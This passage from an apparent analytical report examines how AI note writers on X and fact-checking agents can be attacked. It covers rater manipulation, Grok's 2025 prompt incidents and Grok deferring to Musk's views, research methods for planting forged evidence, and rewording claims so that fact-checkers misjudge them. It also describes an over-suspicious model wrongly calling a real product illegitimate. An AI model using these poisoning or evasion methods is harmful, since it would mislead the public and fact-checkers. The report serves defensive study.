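Hostile raters could exploit this second list. If they repeatedly voted down accurate notes about polling hours, those notes would enter the filter's prompt as examples of failure, and the filter might then reject new drafts on the subject before any rater saw them. The attack would affect later notes without any retraining, but it would need constant effort because new notes keep replacing old ones. In June about 130 posts a day got a Helpful note from the Community Writer, so its list of 100 successes covered less than a day. The prompt also includes an instruction to reject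 a draft only if it matches a specific pattern in the failed notes.

The Screenshot Rejector checks notes on posts that contain images or video. It receives screenshots of the post, including several frames of any video, and full-page screenshots of the sources. If a note says that a video is old, the source must show exactly the same video. A check like this might have stopped a different AI note writer's mistaken note on the Boston protest footage. If a draft fails the first check, the system runs three more, and the draft must pass all three.

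This filter makes it harder to support a false note with a loosely related page. An attacker could still copy the real video onto a fake news page and give it a false date, and the media would match. The filter would not apply to a false closing time posted as plain text.

Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an independent note-writing bot that opens the link in each draft and uses a language model to judge whether the page's text supports the note. Young added this check because models often invent web addresses. It would catch an invented source, but a real page containing planted evidence would pass if its text supported the note.

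### Revision and early deletion

One hour after a note is submitted, and again after three hours, the Community Writer can research the post afresh and draft a replacement if the note has not reached Helpful status. Another filter, the Revision Rejector, compares the two versions and looks for changes such as a better source, a stronger argument or a shorter text. The filter is strict, and in June the system submitted replacements for only 1,363 of the 35,993 posts for which the models had drafted them. Any false evidence that has appeared on X or the web since the first draft could influence the replacement.

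A program checks the ratings on submitted notes every 60 seconds. The Deletion Model uses them to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status, and the system deletes notes that seem unlikely to. It normally waits for at least five ratings but can delete a note after three or four if the model is very confident. This spares volunteers from rating notes with little chance of publication. The team reports that the model becomes more accurate as ratings accumulate.

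Early deletion gives the first few raters a lot of influence. A group that opposed a correction could watch for new notes and quickly mark them unhelpful, and three ratings might be enough to remove an accurate note. A note that becomes Not Helpful can still recover if later raters disagree, but contributors can no longer see a deleted note to rate it. Deletion also counts against the writer's hit rate, which determines how many notes it may propose, so repeated attacks could reduce the number of corrections on unrelated subjects.

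The Deletion Model takes into account raters' viewpoints as well as their ratings. X's scoring algorithm gives each rater a number that represents their viewpoint, based on their past ratings. X uses this number to sort raters into positive, neutral and negative groups. The model receives a count of how many people in each group chose each rating and which reasons they ticked. Three "unhelpful" ratings from one group should therefore count less against a note than three from different groups, provided the model has learned that one-sided disapproval is a poor guide to a note's final status.

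An attacker could respond by building accounts with rating histories that place them in different groups. Past ratings and the code for training the Deletion Model are public, so the attacker could also train a rough copy and work out which combinations of early ratings trigger deletion. X has not reported how many deleted notes would have become Helpful if they had stayed up, which would be the best measure of how much damage early deletion can do.

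A mistaken note can be deleted or corrected. The AI account behind the false note about the Boston protest later corrected itself by posting a screenshot of its mistake, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

### Collaborative Notes

Collaborative Notes, a feature X added in February 2026, lets contributors directly influence notes drafted by the AI model Grok. As ratings and suggestions come in, the system writes a new version and decides whether it is a meaningful improvement. People whose suggestions led to an update get a notification and can check whether X adopted their suggestion and why, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026).

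People who know the facts can correct a draft this way before it spreads. For example, a resident might point out that the county extended its polling hours and link to the official announcement. Social Media Today also expects AI drafts to appear faster than human ones.

But suggestions also let outsiders send text directly to the model that edits the note. Someone could suggest a false source, or word a suggestion so that the model treats it as an instruction. A coordinated group could submit the same suggestion in different words to look like independent agreement. Explanations of which suggestions X adopted would help honest contributors improve, but also show attackers which approaches worked.

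Changing a note after people have rated it creates another risk. An attacker could help a harmless draft attract good ratings and then push for a misleading revision. If X carried the old ratings over to the new wording, the revised note could reach or keep Helpful status because of ratings given to the earlier draft. Asking raters to judge each version separately would prevent this but would take more of their time.

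At launch, X let only contributors with Top Writer status start a Collaborative Note, and only on posts in English. That status requires a record of successful notes, and just 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 had it. People who suggest changes need a minimum Writing Impact, a score that reflects how their earlier notes fared. An attacker would therefore have to build up or buy established accounts, and raters would still have to approve the note.

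These limits may not last, since X said it expected to let more people start Collaborative Notes over time. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that X might bring suggestions to its interface for AI note writers if the test went well. Miller and colleagues left Collaborative Notes out of their measurements, so their figures do not measure how often contributors' suggestions improved or damaged a note.

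### Control by X

The six dominant AI note writers all belong to X's Community Writer, and the published code lists the accounts the team uses. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun X's admission process for AI note writers and 32 had submitted notes to raters. Of those 32, 19 were still active, including X's own.

The independent writers also cover a narrower set of posts. About 95% of their notes were on posts from the two smallest feeds, while most of the Community Writer's notes were on posts from the other two. If a misleading post attracts only weak signs of doubt, the Community Writer may be the only AI likely to address it.

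X argues that owning the largest writer gives it no special power. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer runs separately from the company's internal systems and reads and submits notes only through the public interface. It had to pass the same admission tests as other AI writers, and it faces the same limits on how many notes it may propose and the same scoring algorithm. Anyone may inspect, copy or modify the code under its open-source license.

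These constraints would make it hard for the team to publish a note without raters' support, but outside developers are still at a disadvantage. They have to pay to search X or use Grok. X also forbids them to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model on X content, so they may not be able to build their own equivalent of CN Grok. The team that runs the Community Writer also designed the feeds, admission tests and quota rules that its competitors must work with.

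Outsiders can read the published prompts for the writers and filters, and the code for training the selection and deletion models. But they can't tell from these how CN Grok's training changed its judgment on a political subject, or whether X is running the same prompts today.

Some automated note writing also happens outside the official interface. CJR found that an account called Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe had written more than 50,000 notes in a year to warn people about deceptive sites. An attacker could also generate notes with a model and submit them through an ordinary contributor account, avoiding both the AI label and the special tests for AI writers.

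### The Grok incidents of 2025

Two incidents at xAI, the company Musk founded to build Grok, show how much a few lines of instructions can change a model's public answers. Both involved the version of Grok that replies to users on X, not the Community Writer, which did not yet exist in its current form.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?", Grok replied with an answer about attacks on white farmers, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). Musk had often posted about the same subject.

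xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy, according to the statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI blamed an employee who had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the answers around the clock.

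Fortune (2025) reported that in early July xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Another update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7, and over the next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had mistakenly restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The company tested variations of the prompt to find the lines responsible. These included instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of a user's post, and to keep replies engaging. In the full explanation, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI stated that these lines led Grok to reinforce views that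 users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

By xAI's account, the May incident involved only the company's own prompt. In July, the company's mistake gave users more influence, so people who posted extremist material in a thread could push Grok's later replies in the same direction. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. The July incident shows that ordinary X posts can steer a model that reads them, and the Community Writer's X searches expose it to the same kind of influence. The incident does not show a planned attack, since some of these users may just have been posting their opinions.

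Grok can also defer to its owner without being told to. Later that month, users found that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as abortion and immigration. Its published prompt contained no such instruction, so reading it would not have been enough to predict this behavior. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should match the views of Musk or the company. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

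Published prompts can also be incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July replies was not in any of the prompts it had published since May. He attributed this to xAI updating the public copy by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. The Community Writer's public prompts would be stronger evidence of what the system does if X published them that way.

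If someone inserted a political instruction into the Community Writer's prompt, raters could reject the slanted notes. Grok's replies had no such safeguard. Raters would have much more trouble noticing an instruction to decline posts on a particular subject, because they would have no notes to reject. Human contributors and independent AI writers could still cover the subject, and a researcher could look for the gap by comparing their notes with the Community Writer's.

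## Planting false evidence for fact-checking models to find

Evidence poisoning succeeds only if the model's search returns the planted document for the claim in question and the document then outweighs the genuine evidence beside it. A web page with a false poll closing time of 6 p.m. has no effect if the search returns ten other pages instead. It may also have little effect if it appears next to the county's own notice that the polls close at 8.

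Many experiments on planted evidence use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software called a retriever finds the passages in a collection that best match a claim and gives them to a language model. The retriever typically turns each text into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. An attacker can therefore get a passage retrieved by making it resemble the likely query, whether or not the passage is true. The next section covers a different attack, rewording the claim itself.

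### Outweighing genuine evidence

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on fact-checkers that find good evidence as well as the planted text. Earlier attacks often assumed that the model would read only planted text. The attacker in *ADMIT* can add passages to the collection the fact-checker searches, but has no access to the retriever or the model.

The attacker tests a false passage before planting it. They search the web for genuine passages that a fact-checker would probably find, and have a language model write a false passage to counter them. A second model acts as the fact-checker and gives a verdict based on all the passages. If the verdict is still correct, the first model revises the false passage and the test is repeated. The attacker then adds likely search queries to the front of the passage. With the main retriever, the search returned 98% of planted passages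 after this step, up from 84%. In a trial on 100 claims, the false passage needed no revision for 41% of them, and each successful passage cost an average of 1.3 cents.

The researchers tested the attack with 4 retrievers, 11 language models and 4 sets of claims covering general knowledge, climate, health and science. Its success rate averaged 86%, counting only full reversals of the verdict, from supported to refuted or vice versa.

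They report a poisoning rate of 0.93 in a million. The poisoning rate is the number of planted documents divided by the number of documents in the collection. The largest collection held 5,416,568 passages, and the attacker planted up to five for each claim:

5 ÷ 5,416,568 ≈ 0.92 in a million

The rate was much higher in the health and science collections, which held only 6,961 and 5,183 passages. Five passages make up about 0.07% of the health collection and 0.10% of the science collection.

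The tiny rate makes the attack sound more powerful than it is, because it is calculated over millions of passages on other subjects that the retriever never picks for this claim. The share of planted text among the passages the model reads matters much more. The 86% average is in line with tests in which the attacker planted five passages and the model read only five, so false text could displace nearly all the genuine evidence. When the model read ten passages, at least half of them genuine, the attack succeeded 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of model.

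In the hardest test for the attacker, only one of the ten passages was planted, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o still reversed its verdict on 21% of the health claims and 48% of the science claims. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist better.

Claims with little evidence were the easiest to attack. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time when the model's own knowledge, the retrieved evidence and the correct answer all agreed, and 98% of the time when neither the model's knowledge nor the evidence could settle the claim. A new rumor about one polling place is probably closer to the second case.

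### Explanations that help the attacker

Some fact-checking systems break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each, which gives some protection against simple poisoning. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker could plant pages that support the claim. But a system that also searches for who first published the story will find a satirical website, and the planted pages don't address that question.

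Their attack, Fact2Fiction, copies this method. A model splits the claim into as many as ten questions and plans false answers that fit together. The attacker also has the target system check the claim beforehand and reads its explanation to learn the facts behind the verdict. In one example, a system rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, because people could still grow and trade food for personal use. The attack called for documents about registration rules that supposedly restricted growing and trading, because documents that merely repeated the claim would not have addressed the system's reason for rejecting it.

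The explanation also shows which questions matter most. The attacker gives each question a weight and divides the planted documents accordingly:

documents for a question = total documents × the question's weight ÷ the sum of all weights

Suppose an attacker has ten documents and three questions about the polling hours. If the question about the county's official notice has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, that question gets six documents and the others get two each.

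Fact2Fiction attacked two systems, DEFAME and InFact, using about 270 claims that each system had judged correctly. It measured the poisoning rate as a percentage of the documents collected for a single claim, which averaged 823. The lowest rate in its main tests, 1%, therefore means about eight planted documents. ADMIT used five, although its stated rate was about 10,000 times lower. At the 1% rate, Fact2Fiction reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's, compared with 34% and 36% for the strongest earlier attack. With eight times as many documents, it reversed 64% and 60%.

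A fact-checking model's explanations make it more transparent but less secure. When the attacker ignored the explanation and divided the documents evenly, success against InFact at the 1% rate fell by 12.4 percentage points. When the attacker ignored it only in planning the false answers, success fell by 2.6 points. The explanations were most useful for showing an attacker with few documents where to concentrate them. At the 8% rate, dividing the documents evenly lowered success by only three points, because there were enough to cover every question.

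Hiding explanations would do little to stop an attacker with plenty of documents, and it would make honest mistakes harder to spot. Community Notes depends on openness because raters need to see a note's source to judge it. He and colleagues cite Grok, which replies publicly, as an example of a system an attacker could question in this way, although they did not attack it. Someone with a contributor account could also read a proposed note and plant evidence against it before the Community Writer researches the post again an hour later.

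### Agents that search the web

A search agent is a model that chooses its own queries, opens pages and can search again. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether planted pages could get 13 models to recommend a particular product or service. They saved real Google results and replaced either the first result or the top three with planted pages, without publishing anything online. Success rates ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash.

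The kind of planted material also made a large difference:

| Planted material | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives the model an instruction | 0.3% |
| Hidden text that presents a false fact | 2.4% |
| A false summary in the search results, above a harmless page | 1.2% |
| One page that poses as an institution's | 14.2% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8% |
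| Three pages that agree and cite one another | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, almost never worked on the models, but pages that looked like good evidence misled them much more often. Agreeing pages from distinct sources were especially effective. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institution's page or changing its position in the results made little difference. Three agreeing sources would also reassure a careful human, but the model could not detect that one person had written all three.

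Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, varied how persuasively the planted pages made the same false claim. Their test, HAE-GEO, has three levels. At the first, a page such as a forum post simply praises an invented brand. At the second, the praise appears inside an ordinary buying guide or ranking. At the third, the page adds apparent support, such as certifications, test reports and customer ratings. Ten agents answered shopping questions using 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones.

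Even when the prompt warned them about poisoning, the agents recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of the cases where they encountered it at the first level, 36.3% at the second and 38.6% at the third.

The researchers also recorded whether agents checked the brand by searching for independent confirmation and opening a new page that nobody had planted. The warning raised the checking rate from about 2% to 17%, and the rate was the same at all three levels. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to drop a brand it had earlier accepted.

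The figures support a narrower conclusion, that recovery was rare mainly because agents seldom checked a brand after accepting it. Warned agents did so in only 23 cases, and they dropped the brand in 17 of them. This sample is too small to show whether more persuasive pages make recovery less likely.

### Attacks that adapt to defenses

A fixed attack becomes less useful once defenders recognize it. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an attack that improves itself. A language model compares successful and failed attempts, then rewrites its own instructions for forging documents. The attack ran for three rounds against five models answering multi-step questions. The researchers tested each new set of strategies before and after the defense adapted by giving the target model a description of them.

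An attack counted as successful if the model relied on the forged document or refused to answer because it couldn't resolve the contradictions. The average success rate in the three rounds was between 64% and 75% before each update to the defense and between 61% and 65% after it. For the stronger of two fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 56% to 38% when the defense was updated.

Most of the self-improving attack's successes were refusals to answer rather than false answers. In the first round on one set of questions, it got the model GLM-5.1 to rely on forged evidence 20% of the time and to refuse to answer 59% of the time. The fixed attack got the same model to rely on forged evidence 52% of the time and to refuse 7% of the time.

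When an AI note writer refuses, it proposes no note. That would suit an attacker who wants a false post about polling hours to go uncorrected. An attacker who wants a false note on the county's accurate post needs the model to accept the forgery as real.

### True documents that mislead

An attacker may not need to forge evidence. If a neighboring county really closes its polls at 6 p.m., a page about that county could mislead a model that overlooks the county's name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term *Lazy Grounding* for this failure, in which the model uses true evidence to answer the wrong question.

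Researchers changed a detail in each of several benchmark questions so that the answer was different. They then asked agents the original questions but gave them accurate documents about the altered ones. In one example, an agent had to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture. It found an accurate page about the film that the presenters had first announced by mistake, and gave that film as its answer.

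Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for the agent Tongyi Deep Research. But Gemini 3 Flash improved by about nine points on one benchmark, apparently because it could use some of the added facts as clues.

Agents also differed in which search results they opened. Planted results appeared in all 100 searches examined for each of two agents, Tongyi and Gemini. Tongyi opened at least one planted document in 74 of its searches, and Gemini in 2. Gemini lost only 3.3 points on that benchmark.

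A filter that looks for false statements or unreliable publishers would let these documents through, because the neighboring county's official website is a reliable source, though not for this claim.

### From test collections to live search

None of these experiments required an attacker to get a page into the results of a live search engine. Each assumed part of that work was already done:

| Study | How the planted text reached the model | Task |
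|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Researchers added it to a fixed collection, and the retriever had to pick it | Judging claims |
| He and colleagues | Researchers added it to pages saved for each claim, and the retriever had to pick it | Judging claims |
| Chen and colleagues | It replaced the top results of the agent's first search | Recommending products and services |
| Bi and colleagues | Researchers added it to a fixed collection, and the main results count only cases in which the agent saw it | Recommending products |
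| Wang and colleagues | Researchers inserted it into the search results, which software then sorted again | Answering questions with several steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers added it to a fixed collection or to Google results, which software sorted by similarity to the query | Answering factual questions |

The risk in a live search is the chance that the search returns a planted page multiplied by the chance that the page then misleads the model. If a page appears in 5% of searches about a claim and misleads the model in 40% of those cases, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. The experiments mostly measure how often a planted page misleads the model once it has been returned. How often a search returns the page depends on factors they leave out, such as how the search engine treats new websites, links between sites and spam. The results for product recommendations may also not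 carry over to fact-checking, because a recommendation has no single correct answer.

Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 in which the investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. The case shows that planted pages can influence deployed chatbots, but not how often they do. Planted pages may also reach a model through its training data, which a later section examines in the case of the pro-Russian Pravda network.

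On X, an attacker can sometimes bypass the AI note writer's search by suggesting a source in a note request. AI note writers also rely heavily on sites where anyone can publish. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, counted about 67,700 links in AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X was the most common source, with 8.0% of the links, followed by English Wikipedia with 5.7% and Reuters with 3.6%. X, Wikipedia, YouTube and Instagram together supplied nearly a fifth of the links. In human-written notes, X accounted for 2.3% of the links and English Wikipedia's main site for 0.4%.

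Many of these links may be reliable. A link to X can lead to an election office's official account, and Wikipedia's editors remove many false changes. But an attacker who posts on these sites doesn't have to build a new website's reputation. The counts cover only links in finished notes, so they don't show which other pages influenced the models.

Models often can't read official sources. Government sites blocked DiResta's election bot, and the bot couldn't always read the replies to rumors that officials sometimes posted on Facebook or X. Until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the official information, a planted page may be one of the few sources a model can find, and ADMIT worked best when there was little other evidence. Election offices could help by letting bots read their pages on voting hours and locations.

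### Judging the source

The most obvious defense is to trust established publishers more than unknown ones. This would probably stop a fake local newspaper that went online last week, but none of the six studies tested a dedicated check on publishers' reputations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real fact-checking systems also consider a document's publisher and date, while their tests used only its text. One of their sample passages began with "Reuters", and a system that checked the web address could have detected that Reuters had not published it.

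A reputation check would help less against a false edit on Wikipedia, a post from an established X account or the true page about the neighboring county. A strict list of approved sources could also leave a model with nothing to cite if those sources block its access. The model would then avoid proposing a false note but also fail to propose a correct one.

### Filtering and isolating documents

Filters that look only at the text are poor at catching planted evidence. A common one measures perplexity, which is how unlikely a text's wording is, according to a language model. It can catch garbled text, but forged documents written by a language model read as naturally as genuine ones. Fake-news detection software labeled nearly all of ADMIT's passages as real.

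Another filter looks for groups of unusually similar documents, which might come from one attacker. At the 1% poisoning rate, it cut Fact2Fiction's success from 42% to 26% against DEFAME and from 46% to 27% against InFact. The filter could remove legitimate pages too, for example when many newspapers print the same news agency report.

Another approach is to have the model answer from each document separately, so one persuasive forgery can't affect how it reads the others. The system then combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. Suppose a search for when the polls close returns ten pages. Two planted pages give 6 p.m., three genuine ones give 8 p.m. and five don't mention the time. The correct answer wins three votes to two, but two more planted pages would reverse the result.

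Voting often made ADMIT more successful, probably because its passages all took a clear position while some genuine ones did not. Grouping similar passages and scoring each group worked better, although some attacks still succeeded. Wang and colleagues found that RobustRAG, which isolates documents, gave moderate protection against their self-improving attack.

### Cross-checking and warnings

Searching again helps only if the new search finds evidence that wasn't planted. Bi and colleagues tested two models, each working either from a single set of search results or as an agent that could keep searching. Both recommended fewer invented brands when they could keep searching. But when Wu and colleagues attacked agents that could rephrase their queries and search repeatedly, the attacks' success rate rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the researchers planted more passages. Each new search drew on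 the same poisoned collection, so the agent found more apparent confirmation.

Warnings are easy to add and usually help. A prompt telling models to examine and compare sources cut the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% against Gemini 3 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% against MiniMax-M2.7. In HAE-GEO, a warning cut the rate at which Kimi K3 recommended invented brands from 32–38% to 11–24%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6. On average, warned agents made 1.8 more searches or page visits per question and processed about 25% more text, and their answers were slightly less useful.

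To counter true but misapplied documents, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The model then gave the answer to the altered question 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%. But its accuracy on the original questions rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so it must have replaced many of those errors with different ones.

A more specific warning can work better. On one set of questions, telling GLM-5.1 about the strategies behind the self-improving attack cut the attack's first-round success rate from 69% to 16%. The same information helped Qwen-Turbo much less, reducing the success rate from 71% to 60%. Defenders would rarely have such a complete description of a real attacker's methods.

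Too much suspicion can also cause errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test by Chen and colleagues. It also answered ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, with no planted pages present. In eight answers, it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. A note writer this suspicious might decline to correct many false posts.

When a false answer gets through, some tools can trace it to the documents that probably caused it. A platform could then review other notes that relied on those documents. Wei and colleagues found no defense in the misinformation literature aimed directly at attacks that keep genuine evidence out of search results, or at attacks that need only one planted document.

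Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether agreeing sources are independent, because their most successful attacks exploited the counting of such sources. In the polling-hours case, a model would have to find out whether three local sites had each contacted the county or had all copied one anonymous post. The researchers did not build or test such a check, and the text of the pages may not show where each site got its information.

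## Wording false claims so that fact-checking models pass them

An attacker who rewords a claim only has to write the post, and doesn't need to plant false evidence where the model will find it. A fact-checking system takes its search queries from the post and compares the post with what it finds, so the wording can affect every later step. The attacker needs no access to the model or its sources, and can try out different versions on another fact-checker before posting.

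If the attack works on an AI note writer, the model judges the false post accurate and proposes no note. If someone asks Grok about the post, its public reply might confirm the false claim.

### One claim, four steps

Suppose a post states that the clock tower in Tarnfield, an invented town, dates from 1890, while the town council's website gives 1920. The claim is easy to check in this form.

A fact-checking system first has to detect that the post makes a claim worth checking. The author could try to avoid detection by asking who else is proud of a clock tower from Queen Victoria's reign, which ended in 1901. The post still implies a false date, but it now looks like a sentimental question. On X, people who request notes can catch such a post even if software would miss it.

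Next, the system turns the claim into search queries. If the post mentions only "the old timepiece above the market", local readers would still know which tower the author meant, but the query may contain neither "Tarnfield" nor "clock tower".

The system then has to match evidence to the claim. The phrase "late nineteenth century" shares no words with "opened in 1920", so search software that compares words may rank the council's page below a general article on Victorian clocks.

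Finally, the model gives a verdict. The author could add two true statements, that the tower has four faces and that public donations paid for it. The model would then find support for two of the three statements and might pass the whole post. The author could also write that the tower is older than the railway station, which opened in 1905. The model would then have to find two dates and compare them, and an error in either could make the verdict wrong.

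### Typos, aliases and casual speech

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 attacks that change only the claim. Twenty-two alter characters or words, for example with typos, look-alike letters, rare aliases or a generic term in place of a name. The other 16 produce new sentences, which may use casual speech, mix true facts with false ones or require several steps of reasoning.

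Many of the results are dated because they come from systems that predate large language models. In a 2021 test, the share of relevant documents found by a Wikipedia search tool fell from 90% to 72.2% when the wording was casual.

FactEval, a 2025 benchmark, tested Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 7B and BERT, a language model from 2018, on claims altered by 17 kinds of small edits. Liu and colleagues report that all of them were vulnerable. Typos, phonetic spellings and tautologies were among the most damaging edits, and Llama 3 was fooled most often.

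Newer search models handle simple edits much better than older ones. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested software that looks for an existing fact-check of a post. On one set of tweets, typos lowered the ranking scores of older BERT-based models by 8 to 16 percentage points. The score of NV-Embed-v2, built from a larger language model, changed by less than one point. Ordinary rewrites by GPT-4o did little harm to any of the models and sometimes improved the match, so an attacker has to search for a wording that causes errors.

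### Attacking fact-checkers that search the web

Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, automated that search. Their attack uses GPT-4o to rewrite a claim with strategies from three families:

- **Disrupting the search:** rare synonyms, descriptions in place of names, irrelevant background, or key words scattered across several clauses.
- **Disrupting the reasoning:** true but irrelevant statements, tangled sentences, conditional phrasing or double negatives.
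- **Adding steps:** indirect references that the model must resolve, or a simple fact restated as a relationship between several things.

The attack sends each rewrite to a stand-in fact-checker, a version of GPT-4o with web search. Another copy of GPT-4o evaluates how the verdict and explanation changed, and a planning module then decides whether to refine the wording or switch strategies. This repeats for up to ten rounds. The attacker doesn't need access to the real target's internals.

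The researchers used 1,642 real-world claims, split almost evenly between true and false, and attacked three systems. HiSS splits a claim into parts and answers a series of questions about each. LEMMA runs several searches, and DEFAME chooses its tools and how deeply to search. For comparison, the researchers tried four character-level edits from FactEval: digits in place of letters, look-alike letters, swapped letters and phonetic spellings.

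| Fact-checker | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy under DECEIVE-AFC | DECEIVE-AFC success rate | Best FactEval edit's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |

Under attack, LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than guessing, which would score about 50% on these claims. The stand-in's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 57.4%.

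These success rates count both false claims that passed and true claims that the systems rejected, but only the first kind helps someone spread a falsehood. The stand-in did well on the original claims partly because it often found published fact-checks that contained them. Rewording may have worked partly by keeping the stand-in from finding those articles, an effect that would not apply to a new rumor with no published fact-check.

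The study does not show whether attacks succeeded because the systems' searches failed or because the systems judged the claims badly. Their explanations changed more in successful attacks than in failed ones, but either problem could cause that.

### Persuasive wording

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite claims using techniques from propaganda research, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. They started with 23 techniques and kept 15 after checking whether the rewrites preserved the correct verdict.

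The 14,055 test claims came from two benchmarks based on Wikipedia: FEVER, which has short claims, and FEVEROUS, which has longer claims and more evidence for each. The researchers trained three models, RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to judge the claims. They gave the models the correct evidence so that the test measured only judgment.

The study simulated two attackers. The "blind" attacker picks a technique at random. The "oracle" attacker can see the model's score for every version of a claim and picks the most damaging version.

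With correct evidence, RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER was 94.3%. The strongest of six simpler attacks, which included typos, paraphrasing and translation into German and back, reduced it to 84.5%. The blind persuasion attack reduced it to 76.4%, and the oracle attack to 16.4%. The pattern was similar for Mistral and for Llama 3, both with and without Llama 3's special training.

The type of error matters more than the overall accuracy:

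| RoBERTa's errors with correct evidence | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| False claims passed, blind attacker | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| False claims passed, oracle attacker | 75.9% | 43.4% |
| True claims rejected, blind attacker | 39.2% | 44.9% |
| True claims rejected, oracle attacker | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Persuasive wording mostly made true claims look false. Adding a random propaganda technique to a falsehood rarely gets it past a model that has the right evidence. Without evidence, RoBERTa passed about 31% of the false claims under this blind attack. The oracle results are an upper limit, since a real attacker usually can't see the target's scores. DECEIVE-AFC's attacker knows more than the blind attacker but less than the oracle, because it tests versions of a claim on a stand-in for the target model.

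Vague wording was the most effective technique, getting 38% of false claims past RoBERTa on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS even with the evidence supplied. Techniques that attacked someone's reputation or changed the subject almost never worked.

The researchers measured retrieval by the share of the correct evidence that appeared in the top five search results. On FEVER, the blind attack reduced this share by 17.4 percentage points for a search tool that matches words and by 8.0 points for one that compares meanings. Vague wording again caused the largest losses, 54 and 44 points averaged over the two benchmarks.

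Repeating words got 17% of false claims past the model. It lowered the search tools' scores by only 6 and 2 points, because the repeated words were already in the claim. The researchers tested the search and the verdict separately, so the study does not show how many false claims would pass a complete system.

### Whether the false claim survives

A fact-checking model's changed verdict is weak evidence that it was fooled if the rewrite corrected the false claim or made it too vague to matter. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B rewrite 400 false claims in five styles. In one example, Mistral was asked to disguise the false claim that a 2007 film was from 2010, but its rewrite gave the correct year. The usual scoring counted this as a successful attack.

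Their software breaks a claim into basic facts, such as dates and quantities, and checks whether the rewrite still expresses all of them. It agreed with human reviewers 87.5% of the time. When Mistral rewrote claims by leaving out details, Gemma 7B stopped rejecting 78.4% of them, but only one of the 375 claims tested fooled it with the original falsehood intact. By this stricter measure, no rewriting style fooled Gemma more than 8.8% of the time. BERT, an older model, was much easier to fool. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites did so 51.7% of the time with the falsehood intact.

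Cen and colleagues also took 40 rewrites that had fooled a fact-checker by changing the claim and had GPT-4.1 restore the original false claim in each. Only nine of the repaired rewrites still fooled the fact-checker.

Text-similarity scores did not catch the problem. GPT-4.1's rewrites that left out details fooled Gemma 41.1% of the time, and the success rate was still 40.3% after a similarity filter. By the stricter measure, it was 2.1%.

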